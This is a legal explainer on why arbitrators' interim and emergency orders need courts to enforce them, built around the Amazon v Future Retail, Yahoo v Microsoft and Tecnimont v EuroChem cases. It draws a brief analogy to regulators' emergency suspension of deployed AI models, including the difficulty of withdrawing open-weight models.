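# Arbitrators' inability to enforce interim measures, and emergency suspension of deployed AI systems

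## Why an arbitrator's interim order needs a court

Arbitration is a private way to settle a dispute, in which the parties agree to have one or more people of their choosing decide it instead of a judge. These arbitrators can order a party to stop doing something while the case is running, but only a court can force the party to obey. Does a regulator or developer face the same problem when it wants an AI model out of use while the model's safety is in dispute?

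Most arbitration begins with a clause in a contract. Two companies, for example, agree that an *arbitral tribunal* will decide any future dispute between them. The tribunal may be one person or a panel, and the companies can choose how to appoint it. The International Council for Commercial Arbitration's handbook for judges (ICCA, 2024) describes arbitration as a substitute for going to court that rests on the parties' agreement and ends in a final and binding decision.

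Every arbitration also has a *seat*, meaning the country whose arbitration law governs the proceedings and whose courts supervise them. Nobody has to be there in person. If the seat is in Tokyo, the arbitrators can hear witnesses in Dubai and sign their decision in Toronto, and courts will still treat the decision as made in Tokyo.

Many countries have based their arbitration statutes on the *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 1985 and amended in 2006. A model law has legal force only once a legislature enacts it, and the legislature may change the text first.

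Arbitrators' decisions differ in how final they are. An *award* settles an issue for good, such as who owes what, who pays the costs, or whether a claim came too late. The tribunal cannot reopen that issue, even if it changes its mind. A *procedural order* organises the case, for instance by setting a timetable. ICCA advises judges to ask whether a decision finally settles something, since calling an order an "award" does not make it one.

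An *interim measure* is a temporary order that holds a situation in place, or stops a harm, until the tribunal decides the dispute. Benz (2019), in *Strengthening Interim Measures in International Arbitration*, imagines a European battery maker and a Chinese carmaker who build a prototype electric car together at the carmaker's plant in the United States. They fall out over missed deadlines, and the battery maker fears that the carmaker will move the prototype to China before anyone rules on the dispute. An order to leave the car where it is would protect the battery maker without deciding who broke the contract. Article 17 of the Model Law allows a tribunal to make that order. The tribunal can also order a party to preserve evidence, to keep assets available for a later award, or to refrain from something that would damage the arbitration itself.

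To get an interim order under Article 17A, the battery maker must show that it is likely to suffer harm that damages could not adequately repair, and that this harm substantially outweighs the harm the order would do to the carmaker. It must also show a reasonable possibility of winning the case. If the tribunal later concludes that it should not have made the order, the battery maker is liable for the costs and damage the order caused (Article 17G).

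### Where the arbitrators' power runs out

Suppose the battery maker gets its order and the carmaker ships the prototype anyway. According to Bantekas and Ullah (2023) in *Court-Ordered Interim Measures in International Arbitration*, the order binds the carmaker only because the carmaker agreed to rules under which a tribunal may give orders. Disobeying the order is therefore a breach of contract, and the usual remedy is to go to court. The tribunal cannot seize the carmaker's property or send its directors to prison. That *coercive power* belongs to the state, and two companies cannot give an arbitrator by contract a power that neither of them holds.

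However, arbitrators can sometimes impose financial penalties on a party that disobeys an interim order. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline *Applications for Interim Measures* (2015) states that they may do so if the parties have given them the power, through the arbitration agreement or the rules they chose, or if the law of the seat does. But such a penalty is only a debt from one party to the other. If the debtor will not pay, the creditor needs a court to collect it, just as it needs a court to enforce the original order.

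Consent also limits whom a tribunal can give orders to. It cannot order a bank that holds the disputed money, a warehouse that holds the disputed goods, or a hosting company whose servers run the disputed software to do anything, because none of them has signed the arbitration agreement. It can order a party to instruct an outsider, as in the Chartered Institute's example of a parent company that has to give directions to its subsidiary. By the same reasoning, a tribunal could order a software company to tell its hosting provider to shut a service down. If the software company does not pass the instruction on, the provider has no duty to act and may not want to lose a customer.

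Bantekas and Ullah argue that arbitration laws give courts a supporting role partly because outsiders may hold what a fair hearing depends on and have no reason to cooperate, which they regard as one of the main reasons for that role. But in 2022 the US Supreme Court held, in *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare*, that a federal statute on gathering evidence for foreign proceedings does not extend to private commercial arbitrations abroad. A private commercial tribunal with its seat in Munich therefore cannot rely on that statute to get a federal judge's help in obtaining documents from a company in Michigan.

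### Why the New York Convention helps so little

Final awards have this weakness much less, if at all. Under the New York Convention of 1958, which has 172 contracting states according to ICCA, national courts must enforce arbitral awards made in other countries. They may refuse only on seven grounds, which do not include disagreement with the arbitrators about the facts or the law. A winner can take an award to a country where the loser has assets and ask a judge there to seize them.

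The Convention covers "awards" but does not define the word. ICCA maintains that interim measures are generally not awards, because they last only as long as the arbitration and the tribunal can reopen them at any time. Some courts have reasoned instead that a tribunal's decision on temporary protection ends the parties' dispute about that protection, and is therefore final in the relevant sense. ICCA finds this unpersuasive, on the ground that nobody agrees to arbitration in order to resolve questions of arbitral procedure. That reply is more convincing for an order setting a timetable than for one about the prototype, which is what the parties are fighting over. ICCA's point about reopening is stronger, since the tribunal may lift a measure days after a court enforces it.

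National courts differ in how they treat interim rulings, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. US courts will enforce an interim ruling as an award if it finally disposes of a self-contained issue, an approach that dates to a 1985 coal supply case, *Island Creek Coal Sales v. City of Gainesville*. The Swiss Federal Tribunal in 2010 called it "dangerous" to treat interim measures as awards. In many other countries, judges have decided too few cases for anyone to predict the outcome, and that uncertainty is nearly as bad as a refusal for a company with a prototype on the dockside.

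In many places, arbitrators can issue their measure as an "interim award". The Chartered Institute suggests this where they doubt that a party will comply, because the title has some persuasive effect. Its default recommendation is still an ordinary reasoned order, which is quicker because some arbitral institutions insist on reviewing every draft award before it is issued, and that may cause considerable delay. An award has a better chance in court than an order, but the court may still disregard the title.

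### The repair that UNCITRAL attempted in 2006

The 1985 Model Law gave tribunals the power to order interim measures but left open whether courts would enforce them. UNCITRAL settled the question in 2006 by adding Article 17H, which requires a court to treat a tribunal's interim measure as binding and to enforce it when a party applies, whatever country the tribunal sat in. The measure need not be an award, so enforcement no longer depends on whether it is final.

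Article 17I lists the only grounds on which a court may refuse to enforce an interim measure, and the court may not reconsider whether the measure was justified. Most of the grounds also apply to final awards, such as the lack of a valid arbitration agreement, a failure to give a party proper notice, or a conflict with public policy. Others apply only to interim measures. A court may refuse if the applicant has not provided the security the tribunal required, or if the tribunal has suspended or ended the measure. It may also refuse if the measure requires something the court has no power to do, although it can instead reword the measure to fit its own procedures without changing the substance.

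The battery maker must therefore first persuade the tribunal to order that the car stay where it is. If the carmaker looks likely to ignore the order, the battery maker can then ask a court in the place where the car is to enforce it. Once the judge has gone through the list in Article 17I and enforced the order, a carmaker that moves the car is defying a state. But the court application takes time, and a car can leave the country in an afternoon.

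A request for an interim measure also warns the other side. UNCITRAL addressed this with the *preliminary order* in Articles 17B and 17C. A party may ask the tribunal, without telling its opponent, to order the opponent not to frustrate the measure it is about to request. The tribunal must notify all parties as soon as it has decided and hear the opponent at the earliest practicable time. The order lapses after twenty days unless the tribunal replaces it with an interim measure. Under Article 17C(5), the preliminary order binds the parties, but courts cannot enforce it.

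A tribunal grants a preliminary order because it thinks a party may misbehave if warned, yet it then relies on that party's willingness to obey. Bantekas and Ullah expect parties seeking such an order to prefer a court, where a judge can act without notice and compel compliance. Arbitration practitioners also disagree about whether tribunals should be able to make orders without notice. In Queen Mary University of London's *2012 International Arbitration Survey* (2012), 51% of respondents were in favour and 43% against. Support was only 35% among companies' own lawyers, whose employers would be subject to such orders.

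In May 2026, UNCITRAL's list of enactments counted legislation based on or influenced by the Model Law in 93 states and 127 jurisdictions. Only 35 of those states had national legislation based on the amended 2006 text, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Another 15 provinces, territories and similar jurisdictions also had legislation based on the 2006 text, including Hong Kong, Ontario and Florida. Germany, India and Singapore are listed with legislation based on the older version. England, France and the United States at federal level, where many international arbitrations are seated, are not on the list.

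The count is only a rough guide to where a measure is enforceable. UNCITRAL warns that legislatures can depart from the Model Law, so a listed jurisdiction may not have enacted Article 17H word for word. The count can also miss places where measures are enforceable. German courts, as Benz describes, will enforce interim measures from tribunals seated abroad, although Germany's entry predates the 2006 amendments. Even where a legislature has copied the 2006 text faithfully, it is unclear whether an "arbitral tribunal" includes an *emergency arbitrator*, whom an arbitral institution can appoint within days to rule on urgent requests before the full tribunal exists. The Model Law's definition of "arbitral tribunal" does not mention emergency arbitrators.

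### What arbitrators can do without a judge

Lawyers mention the *adverse inference* first. If a party withholds a document, the tribunal may assume that the document would have hurt that party's case. Arbitrators seem reluctant to do this openly. In the 2012 survey, 86% of respondents had seen tribunals explicitly draw such an inference in no more than two arbitrations, and practitioners explained in interviews that arbitrators fear giving the loser a ground for attacking the award. The inference also helps only when a party withholds evidence. If a prototype has gone to China despite the tribunal's order, the tribunal can infer nothing useful from that.

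Costs are more flexible. A tribunal can take bad conduct into account when deciding who pays for the arbitration, and the amount can be substantial in a large case. But this sanction usually comes late. García Olmedo (2023), in *Injunctions*, reports an observation that many arbitrators hesitate to impose costs consequences before the end of the case. Damages come even later, in the final award, where the tribunal can include any extra loss the disobedience caused. But the tribunal will normally have granted the measure because money could not adequately repair the harm.

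The remaining option is a penalty. Lawyers involved in a case under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a large arbitral institution, have described on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog how the tribunal imposed one. A construction company had contracted with a public body to refurbish infrastructure and had given it a bank guarantee as security. The company ended the contract, alleging breaches by the public body, and started an arbitration. The public body then cashed the guarantee. The tribunal ordered it to place the money in escrow, out of both parties' reach, until the case was over, but more than six months later it had not done so.

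The company asked for a daily fine. Neither the law of the seat nor the law of the public body's country granted or denied arbitrators the power to impose one. The tribunal decided that it could do so, because earlier decisions supported the power and judges in both countries could impose similar penalties. Under the Chartered Institute's guideline, which requires a specific grant of power, it might well have decided otherwise. It set the penalty at 0.1% of the cashed guarantee for each day of delay, a rate borrowed from the contract's clause on late completion, and capped the total at the amount of the guarantee. The money was to go to the company.

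A penalty of 0.1% a day comes to more than a third of the sum in a year, far more than it would cost to borrow the money, but the public body still did not comply. The penalty accrued until the tribunal made its final award and added it to the damages. The company therefore got a claim for money in a final award, the kind of decision that courts enforce under the New York Convention. But it never got the escrow deposit, so the interim measure failed in its purpose of protecting the company during the case.

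### How often parties obey

On the available evidence, most parties comply with a tribunal's interim measures voluntarily. According to a widely quoted 2012 survey by the School of International Arbitration at Queen Mary University of London, sponsored by the law firm White & Case, tribunals granted 35% of the applications for interim measures they received, and parties complied voluntarily with 62% of the measures granted. In 10% of cases, the successful applicant went to a court for enforcement.

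The 62% figure comes from respondents' reports about their own cases, not from a count of case files. Wolters Kluwer's *Anti-arbitration* (2012) puts the sample at 710, which is large, but the arbitrators, lawyers in private practice and in-house counsel surveyed all had some reason to think well of arbitration, or at least to remember the cases in which it worked. The survey is also fourteen years old. Benz and the Kluwer Arbitration Blog both cite the figure, but they are repeating the same finding, so their agreement is not further evidence for it.

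Voluntary compliance also varied widely by region, from 68% in North America and Western Europe to 39% in Eastern Europe. Applications to court showed the opposite pattern, rising from 3% of granted measures in North America to 23% in Eastern Europe and Latin America. Even if every application to a court followed a refusal to comply, about 28% of measures led to neither voluntary compliance nor a request for enforcement. Some of those disputes may have settled. In others, the applicant may have decided that the harm was already done and a court could no longer help.

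One reason to obey an order that the tribunal cannot enforce is that the same tribunal will decide the case. A party that ignores the order will later have to ask the tribunal to believe its witnesses, and the tribunal will also decide on costs. Where the law lets courts enforce interim measures, a refusal may also delay enforcement by only a few weeks. These pressures work on a party that expects to stay in the arbitration and cares about the result, but they do little to deter a party that stands to gain more from the forbidden act than it could lose in the award.

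### Going straight to a judge

A party that doubts its opponent's good faith can go to a court first. Under Article 9 of the Model Law, asking a court for interim protection is compatible with an agreement to arbitrate. Bantekas and Ullah recount that UNCITRAL added Article 17J in 2006 because Article 9 did not clearly give courts the power to grant such requests, and some judges were unwilling to act where national legislation was silent. Article 17J gives courts the same power to issue interim measures for arbitrations as they have for their own cases, even when the arbitration has its seat abroad.

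A court has most of the powers a tribunal lacks. It can fine or imprison people who disobey an *injunction*, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. It can also bind banks and other outsiders, and it can act before a tribunal exists. García Olmedo cites practical advice to go to court when the matter is urgent or the other side must be compelled, and to the tribunal when the other side is likely to respect its orders. Going to court makes public a dispute that arbitration would usually keep confidential, and it means paying local lawyers. English law also offers an intermediate option, the *peremptory order*. If a party disobeys a tribunal's order, the tribunal can issue a second one with a deadline, which a court may enforce.

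Some countries limit when parties to an arbitration can get interim relief from a court. The Slovak Supreme Court has held that once arbitration has begun, courts may enforce a tribunal's interim measure but may not issue one of their own. French law takes a similar approach once the tribunal is in place. In 2009, a Luxembourg appeal court went further and held that a clause sending all disputes to arbitration barred the parties from seeking any interim relief in court, a decision that Bantekas and Ullah treat as exceptional.

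A court's power to compel also tends to end at its country's border. A judge can order a company to freeze its assets worldwide, but whether a foreign court will help enforce that order depends largely on treaties between the two countries, and Bantekas and Ullah find that states are reluctant to help without a treaty. Using a judge instead of an arbitrator therefore works best when the party, or the thing in dispute, is somewhere the judge can enforce orders.

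### Five questions for a suspension order

A *suspension order* requires that a deployed AI model be temporarily taken out of use for some or all users. Like an interim measure, it is meant to stay in effect while people argue about who is right. Whether it has the same weakness depends on five questions.

1. **Who may order a suspension?** An arbitrator's authority comes from a contract and reaches only the people who signed it. An official's authority comes from a statute, which may cover a great many companies and still leave out the one that matters.

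2. **How long does the order take to get?** An interim measure can come too late even when everybody obeys it, and a model that answers millions of requests a day leaves less time than a lawsuit over a bank guarantee.

3. **Does the order bind before a court acts?** Being bound and being forced are separate things, as the preliminary order of Article 17C shows. Some officials can issue an order that creates a legal duty at once, and others can only ask a judge to issue one.

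4. **What follows disobedience?** The public body in the ICC case faced a penalty that kept growing and decided to let it grow. A fine works on a company only if paying it is worse than complying.

5. **Who can technically switch the model off?** A *hosted model* runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over the internet, so whoever controls the servers can cut them off. An *open-weight model* is different, because anyone can download its *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run it on their own machines. Once copies are in circulation the developer can obey an order to withdraw the model to the letter, and the copies will go on running.

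## Amazon v Future Retail: an emergency arbitrator's order that was ignored

Forming a full tribunal can take months, particularly, as Norton Rose Fulbright notes, when one party is obstructive. A party that needs an interim measure sooner can go to court or ask for an emergency arbitrator. Amazon asked for an emergency arbitrator in October 2020 to stop an Indian retailer, Future Retail, from selling its shops to a rival. Amazon got the order after 20 days. Future refused to obey it, and Amazon was still in the Indian courts sixteen months later when the rival took over many of the shops.

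### From application to order

The Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC) administered Amazon's case. Under its current rules, in force since January 2025, a party applies to SIAC's Registrar, explains what order it wants and why, and normally sends its opponent a copy. If SIAC accepts the application, it appoints an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, according to JD Supra's *Key Changes in the 2025 SIAC Arbitration Rules*. The arbitrator has 14 days from appointment to make an order or award, unless the Registrar extends the time (SIAC, 2025). The Registrar must approve the decision before the arbitrator issues it.

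The ICC has kept to a similar timetable. Its 2021 rules normally allowed two days to appoint an emergency arbitrator, and 15 days from when the arbitrator received the file to issue the order. An ICC emergency arbitrator can issue only an order, not an award. This means the ICC does not review a draft first, but the decision may be harder to enforce.

An opponent that receives a copy of the application also has time to act on it, for example by moving assets out of reach. Freshfields identifies this weakness in SIAC's 2016 rules. Both institutions now let an emergency arbitrator make a first order before the opponent knows of the request. SIAC's version, the *protective preliminary order*, has the same purpose as the Model Law's preliminary order. According to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *SIAC Rules 2025*, the arbitrator must decide on it within 24 hours of appointment, so an applicant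 can have an order about two days after SIAC accepts its request.

The safeguards apply after the order is made. The applicant must give its opponent all the case papers within 12 hours of SIAC sending out the order, or the order expires three days after its date. The arbitrator must hear the opponent as soon as practicable, and the order lapses after 14 days in any event.

The ICC introduced its own version in its 2026 rules, which apply to requests for arbitration filed on or after 1 June 2026, according to King & Spalding's *The ICC Introduces Its 2026 Arbitration Rules*. Some ICC emergency arbitrators were already willing to make preliminary orders, according to A&O Shearman's *ICC 2026 Rules*, but no rule expressly gave them the power. HSF Kramer's *ICC Arbitration Rules 2026* reports that the ICC intends these orders for cases where a warning might lead a party to dissipate assets or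 destroy evidence. After making such an order, the arbitrator must immediately give the other parties a reasonable opportunity to respond, and may then change or revoke it. Mondaq's *Beyond the Terms of Reference* notes that the ICC otherwise leaves the next steps largely to the arbitrator, while SIAC prescribes them in detail.

These procedures produce an order faster but don't make it easier to enforce, so a company willing to ignore an order issued after two weeks of argument can also ignore one issued after 24 hours.

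### What Amazon had paid for

In August 2019, Amazon agreed to invest 14.31 billion rupees in Future Coupons, a company controlled by the Biyani family. Future Coupons held 9.82% of Future Retail, India's second-largest operator of physical shops, and passed Amazon's money on to the retailer the day it arrived. In return, Future Retail could not sell its shops without the consent of Future Coupons, which itself needed Amazon's consent. Future Retail also promised never to sell them to certain "restricted persons", including Mukesh Ambani's Reliance group. The promise covered at least 1,534 shops, according to the contract clause reproduced in the Supreme Court of India's *Future Coupons Private Limited and Others v. Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC* (2022).

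Then the pandemic closed the shops. Future Retail said it owed about 200 billion rupees and was at serious risk of insolvency. On 29 August 2020 its board approved a sale of the retail business to Reliance for more than 250 billion rupees.

Amazon applied to SIAC on 5 October 2020. The seat was New Delhi, so Indian arbitration law governed the case even though the institution was in Singapore. SIAC appointed V.K. Rajah, a Singapore senior counsel. The Delhi High Court's *Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC v. Future Coupons Private Limited* (2021) records what followed. On 6 October, Future Retail objected that it had no arbitration agreement with Amazon. On 9 October, Amazon asked the Future companies to promise to leave things as they were until Rajah had ruled, but they declined. Rajah heard both sides by video on 16 October and made his order on 25 October.

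Rajah forbade the Future companies and the Biyanis to take any step towards completing the sale, including asking regulators to approve it. They also could not dispose of the shops in any other way without Amazon's written consent. The order took effect at once and was to last until the full tribunal decided otherwise. Amazon had seven days to give the Future side an undertaking to pay damages if the order proved wrong. Rajah accepted that the pandemic had caused Future substantial losses, but The Free Press Journal's *Sale of Future Retail assets gravely compromised Amazon's interests* quotes his view that economic hardship alone does not excuse a party from its legal obligations.

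Future Retail's objection was serious because it had not signed the agreement under which Amazon brought the case. Rajah relied on the *group of companies* doctrine, under which Indian law can hold a company to an arbitration agreement that related companies signed. According to the ICC, its 2026 rules allow an emergency application against a company that has not signed the agreement if there is an apparent basis for treating it as bound.

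### Future's refusal

Future carried on with the sale. It argued that Indian law did not recognise emergency arbitrators, so Rajah's order was void. In keeping with this position, it did not appeal the order but sued Amazon in the Delhi High Court. It asked the court to stop Amazon from citing the order in letters to regulators, which Future called unlawful interference with its business.

A judge refused the request on 21 December 2020. The judge found that nothing in Indian law prohibits parties from agreeing to emergency arbitration, according to the text of the judgment on CaseMine, but also thought Future had an arguable case against Amazon, and left the regulators to decide for themselves. India's competition and securities regulators both approved the sale. Future then applied to the National Company Law Tribunal, a state body whose approval the merger needed.

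On 25 January 2021, 92 days after Rajah made his order, Amazon asked the Delhi High Court to enforce it. Justice J.R. Midha began hearing the case three days later. On 2 February he ordered the Future side to leave everything as it stood at 4.50 that afternoon. He gave the same instruction to the authorities dealing with the sale, which no arbitrator could have done. Six days later, two judges of the same court put his order on hold.

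Midha gave his full reasons on 18 March. He found that Future had deliberately violated the emergency order, froze the assets of the Future companies and the Biyanis, and told the Biyanis to explain why he should not send them to prison for up to three months. The appeal judges suspended that decision four days later. By then, five months after the emergency order, the courts had enforced it for a total of ten days.

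The Supreme Court's compromise helped Amazon more. On 22 February 2021 the court allowed the National Company Law Tribunal to continue considering the merger but barred it from giving final approval. The sale could not close without that approval, so Amazon had some of the protection Rajah had ordered, although the court had not yet decided whether his order was enforceable.

### Whether an emergency arbitrator is a tribunal

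Section 17(1) of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act 1996 lets a party ask the "arbitral tribunal" for interim measures "during the arbitral proceedings". Section 17(2) treats the resulting order as a court order and makes it enforceable as one. India therefore had its own route to enforcement, although its statute follows the older version of the Model Law. Amazon could use that route only if Rajah counted as an arbitral tribunal.

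Harish Salve, for Future Retail, argued that he did not. The Act defines a tribunal as a sole arbitrator or a panel of arbitrators, and its other provisions are written for a body that can finally decide the dispute. An emergency arbitrator can decide only a temporary question and loses all power once the real tribunal exists. He is also appointed before there is a tribunal, so in Salve's view he does not act "during" the arbitral proceedings. Salve also argued that India's Law Commission had recommended adding emergency arbitrators to the definition, and Parliament amended the Act in 2015 without doing so. BloombergQuint's *Emergency Arbitrator's Order Isn't Enforceable, Future Retail Argues* reports his complaint that Midha had in effect amended the statute himself.

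On 6 August 2021, the Supreme Court of India ruled for Amazon in *Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC v. Future Retail Limited*. Justice R.F. Nariman accepted that the Act's definition of an arbitral tribunal, read alone, describes one that can give final relief. But the Act's definitions apply "unless the context otherwise requires", and section 17 concerns interim relief. The Act also allows parties to authorise an institution to decide matters for them, and treats the institution's rules as part of their agreement, so the parties agreed to emergency arbitration when they chose SIAC's rules.

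Nariman dealt with timing similarly. Under SIAC's rules, an arbitration begins when the Registrar receives a complete notice of arbitration, well before a tribunal exists, so an emergency hearing takes place during the proceedings. The court also held that Parliament's failure to adopt the Law Commission's proposal does not prove that the existing Act, properly interpreted, excludes what was proposed. Rajah had earlier suggested that Parliament might have thought the addition unnecessary.

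The parties' consent is a strong argument that Future should have obeyed the order. SIAC's rules commit parties to carrying out an emergency order immediately, and BloombergQuint's *Amazon Vs Future Retail* quotes the court's objection to a party that takes part, loses and only then calls the result a nullity. Consent is a weaker argument that a court must treat the order as its own, because two companies cannot create that duty by contract. The court had to rely on its reading of section 17 for that. Salve's best point against that reading was that the Law Commission had proposed an amendment specifically to give emergency arbitrators statutory recognition.

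The court also held that a party cannot appeal under section 37 of the Act against an order enforcing an emergency arbitrator's decision. It set aside both stays of Midha's orders. Rajah's order was now legally enforceable, 285 days after he made it.

### How the shops were lost

The August ruling settled the two legal questions but did not decide whether Midha had treated Future fairly. Future took its complaint of unfair treatment directly to the Supreme Court. On 9 September, with both sides' consent, the court halted the enforcement proceedings in Delhi and told the authorities not to give final approval to the sale for four weeks. The full arbitral tribunal had meanwhile taken over the case, and on 21 October it refused Future's request to lift the emergency order.

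On 1 February 2022, 464 days after the emergency order, the Supreme Court set aside both of Midha's enforcement orders because he had given Future about a day to file a brief note and no proper opportunity for a full reply. The court also cancelled the penalties, which Amazon no longer wanted to pursue. Punishment required wilful disobedience, and the court was not satisfied that Future's had been wilful, partly because in December 2020 the Delhi judge had let both companies press their cases before the regulators.

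By then Reliance had another way to get the shops. Future had fallen behind on its rent, and Reliance had taken over the leases of many shops from their landlords and sublet them back to Future. In late February 2022, Reliance began ending those subleases and moving its own staff in. This was about 490 days after Rajah's order and less than four weeks after the Supreme Court had set aside its enforcement. Reliance ended the subleases for more than 800 shops, over half the number in the 2019 contract. Amazon accused the two companies of fraud.

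The sale never happened. Future's secured lenders voted against it in April 2022, Reliance abandoned it, and by July Future Retail was in insolvency proceedings. According to Delhi High Court records, Amazon filed a new enforcement petition that year, but by then much less was left to protect.

Faster enforcement probably would not have saved the shops. Rajah had forbidden the Future side to transfer them "directly or indirectly", but Reliance was not a party to the arbitration, and a landlord can end a lease without the approval of the tenant's board. The order also gave Future no money to pay its rent. But quick enforcement would have put Amazon in a stronger position to negotiate a rescue while Future still had most of its shops.

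### Yahoo v Microsoft: enforcement in a week

A US court dealt with a similar refusal much faster in 2013. Four years earlier, Yahoo and Microsoft had agreed to combine their search businesses to compete with Google. Yahoo was to move its search advertising from its own system to Microsoft's Bing Ads, one market at a time. It had finished 14 of 16 markets, and the companies had agreed to complete the last two, Taiwan and Hong Kong, by the end of October. Yahoo stopped the move on 20 September because Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, had announced that he would retire, and Yahoo wanted to know whether his successor would be equally committed to the partnership before continuing.

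Microsoft began an emergency arbitration on 26 September under American Arbitration Association rules. The emergency arbitrator heard ten witnesses over two days, including both chief executives. On 14 October he ordered Yahoo to use all efforts to finish the move in Taiwan by 28 October and in Hong Kong by 11 November.

The next day, Yahoo asked the federal court in Manhattan to set the award aside. The day after that, Microsoft asked the court to *confirm* it. Confirmation turns an award into a court judgment, and a party that disobeys the judgment can be punished for *contempt of court* with fines, seizure of assets or prison. At a hearing on 18 October, Microsoft's lawyer told Judge Robert Patterson that Yahoo was not complying. Patterson confirmed the award on 21 October, seven days after the arbitrator made it and 25 days after Microsoft started the arbitration.

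Yahoo made two conflicting arguments about finality. It first argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers, since he could grant only temporary relief and the move to Bing Ads would be irreversible once complete. Patterson agreed that the relief was "in essence, final", but found that the contract gave the arbitrator at least an arguable basis for ordering it. Yahoo then argued that courts cannot confirm interim rulings, which Patterson rejected because he had already found this ruling to be final.

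His second reason in the Southern District of New York's *Yahoo! Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013) was broader. He adopted an earlier judge's view that an award meant to prevent irreparable harm is meaningless unless a party can enforce it when the arbitrator makes it. He also cited a 1982 case in which a court confirmed an order to put a disputed $15 million letter of credit in escrow until the arbitrators reached a decision. This second reason would cover an order like Rajah's, which merely holds a situation in place, whereas the first would not help much because a tribunal can lift such an order without lasting effect.

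Yahoo appealed, and according to Law360's *Yahoo! Inc. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2013), it was still arguing on 6 November that the emergency arbitrator had no authority to force the move. US courts have generally treated emergency arbitrators' decisions like those of full tribunals, and Norton Rose Fulbright regards the United States as the jurisdiction most willing to enforce them.

### Where the time went

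The two emergency arbitrations took about the same time, and so did the first response of each court.

| Stage | Amazon v Future | Yahoo v Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of emergency proceedings to emergency order | 20 days | 18 days |
| Emergency order to the winner's request for enforcement | 92 days | 2 days |
| Request to the court's first enforcement order | 8 days | 5 days |
| Emergency order to first enforcement, in total | 100 days | 7 days |

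Before the first enforcement order, most of the difference came from Amazon waiting to go to court. It had been writing to the regulators about the emergency order and may have hoped they would respect it without a court's help. The larger difference came afterwards, when the Indian appeal judges twice suspended an enforcement order within a week of its being made.

Under the Supreme Court's reading of section 17, the Delhi High Court had the power to enforce Rajah's order on the day he made it. But no Supreme Court ruling had yet settled the point, and Future could use the doubt to delay enforcement for most of a year. Patterson had less to resolve, because US law requires a court to confirm an award unless there is a specific reason not to, and the permitted reasons are so narrow that even a serious mistake by the arbitrator is not enough.

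Midha also acted too hastily. He made his first order eight days after Amazon's petition, and the Supreme Court set aside his orders because he had not given Future enough time to answer. A court can act quickly and still be fair if someone else has already held a proper hearing. Patterson took five days from Microsoft's request, but both companies had already examined witnesses before the arbitrator, and he did not have to weigh the evidence again.

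The two orders are alike on the first three of the five questions. Each arbitrator had authority under a contract, decided in less than three weeks, and made an order that was binding before any court acted. They differ on the fourth, because Yahoo faced contempt of court within a week and Future was never punished. They also differ on who could physically carry out the order. Yahoo controlled the search traffic it had to move, but Future could not keep its shops open without the landlords.

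### Indian law since the ruling

India's Parliament has still not written emergency arbitrators into the Arbitration Act. In October 2024 the government published a draft bill with a new section 9A that would let arbitral institutions provide for an emergency arbitrator before a tribunal exists. SCC Online's *Arbitration and Conciliation (Amendment) Bill 2024* describes the proposal as an attempt to codify the Amazon ruling. In July 2026 India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, complained that the bill was still a draft, though he hoped to see a new version in Parliament, according to Deccan Chronicle's *CJI Flags Delay In Creation Of Arbitration Council Of India* (2026). On 25 November 2026, Business Standard's *Centre plans time-bound disposal of arbitral challenges, decree execution* (2026) still described the government's amendments to arbitration law as proposals.

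The 2021 ruling therefore remains the main authority. It helps a party whose arbitration, like Amazon's in New Delhi, has its seat in India and runs under an institution's rules. Bar and Bench's *Emergency arbitration in India* points out that the ruling did not fully settle the status of emergency orders from arbitrations that have a seat abroad or that no institution administers.

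## Tecnimont v EuroChem: how English courts back an arbitrator's order

Amazon waited most of a year while Indian judges decided whether they had the power to enforce an emergency arbitrator's order. In England, the Arbitration Act 1996 lets a court order a party to comply with an arbitrator's order, and since August 2025 this has applied to emergency arbitrators too. Tecnimont, an Italian engineering company, used this procedure against the Russian fertiliser producer EuroChem in October 2025 and obtained a court order 39 days after the tribunal's. EuroChem ignored both orders.

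### From a tribunal's order to contempt of court

Section 40 of the Act requires the parties to an arbitration to obey the tribunal's orders without delay. If a party disobeys "without showing sufficient cause", section 41(5) allows the tribunal to make a peremptory order "to the same effect", normally with a deadline. Lord Justice Popplewell (2026), in *LLC Eurochem North-West-2 v Tecnimont SPA & Anor*, describes a progression from an ordinary order to a peremptory order and then to a court order. The peremptory order gives the party a last chance to comply. If it still refuses, the tribunal can use its own sanctions, such as adverse inferences and costs, or the dispute can go to a judge.

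Section 42 lets the judge order compliance unless the parties have agreed to exclude that power. The party that won the order usually needs the tribunal's permission to apply, and the tribunal can also apply on its own initiative. Either way, the other side must be given notice. The judge must be satisfied that the time for compliance has passed and that the arbitration offers no further remedy.

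The High Court judge in the EuroChem case, Butcher (2025), followed a 2009 decision, *Emmott v Michael Wilson*, under which courts should normally support the tribunal. A judge does not decide afresh whether the tribunal should have made its order. Under *Emmott*, a court might refuse support if, for example, circumstances have changed since the peremptory order, or the tribunal treated a party unfairly or had no power to make the order.

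Once the judge has ordered compliance, disobedience is contempt of court. The committee that reported on the bill that became the 1996 Act cited imprisonment for contempt as its example of a sanction that arbitrators cannot have.

### Asking the court directly

Section 44 offers a shorter route. It lets a court protect evidence and property or grant a temporary injunction in support of an arbitration, just as it can in its own cases. The court can also make orders against people who aren't parties to the arbitration, and the Arbitration Act 2025 added words to make this clear. In an urgent case, a party can ask the court to preserve evidence or assets without first getting the arbitrators' permission.

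But section 44(5) allows the court to act only where the tribunal, or an institution the parties have authorised to act, lacks the power or cannot act effectively for the time being. Mr Justice Leggatt applied this limit in *Gerald Metals v Timis* (2016). Gerald Metals, a commodities trader, had financed a mine in Sierra Leone and was claiming under a guarantee from the trustee of a trust connected with the businessman Frank Timis. It feared the trustee would move assets out of reach, so it asked the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) for an emergency arbitrator.

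The trustee promised not to sell assets below market value and to give notice of large sales, and the LCIA turned down Gerald Metals' request for an emergency arbitrator. Gerald Metals then asked the High Court to freeze the trust's assets. Leggatt held that section 44 gave him no power to do so, because the LCIA could have appointed an emergency arbitrator or formed the full tribunal quickly if the case had been urgent enough. A party therefore cannot turn to the court just because the institution has refused its request.

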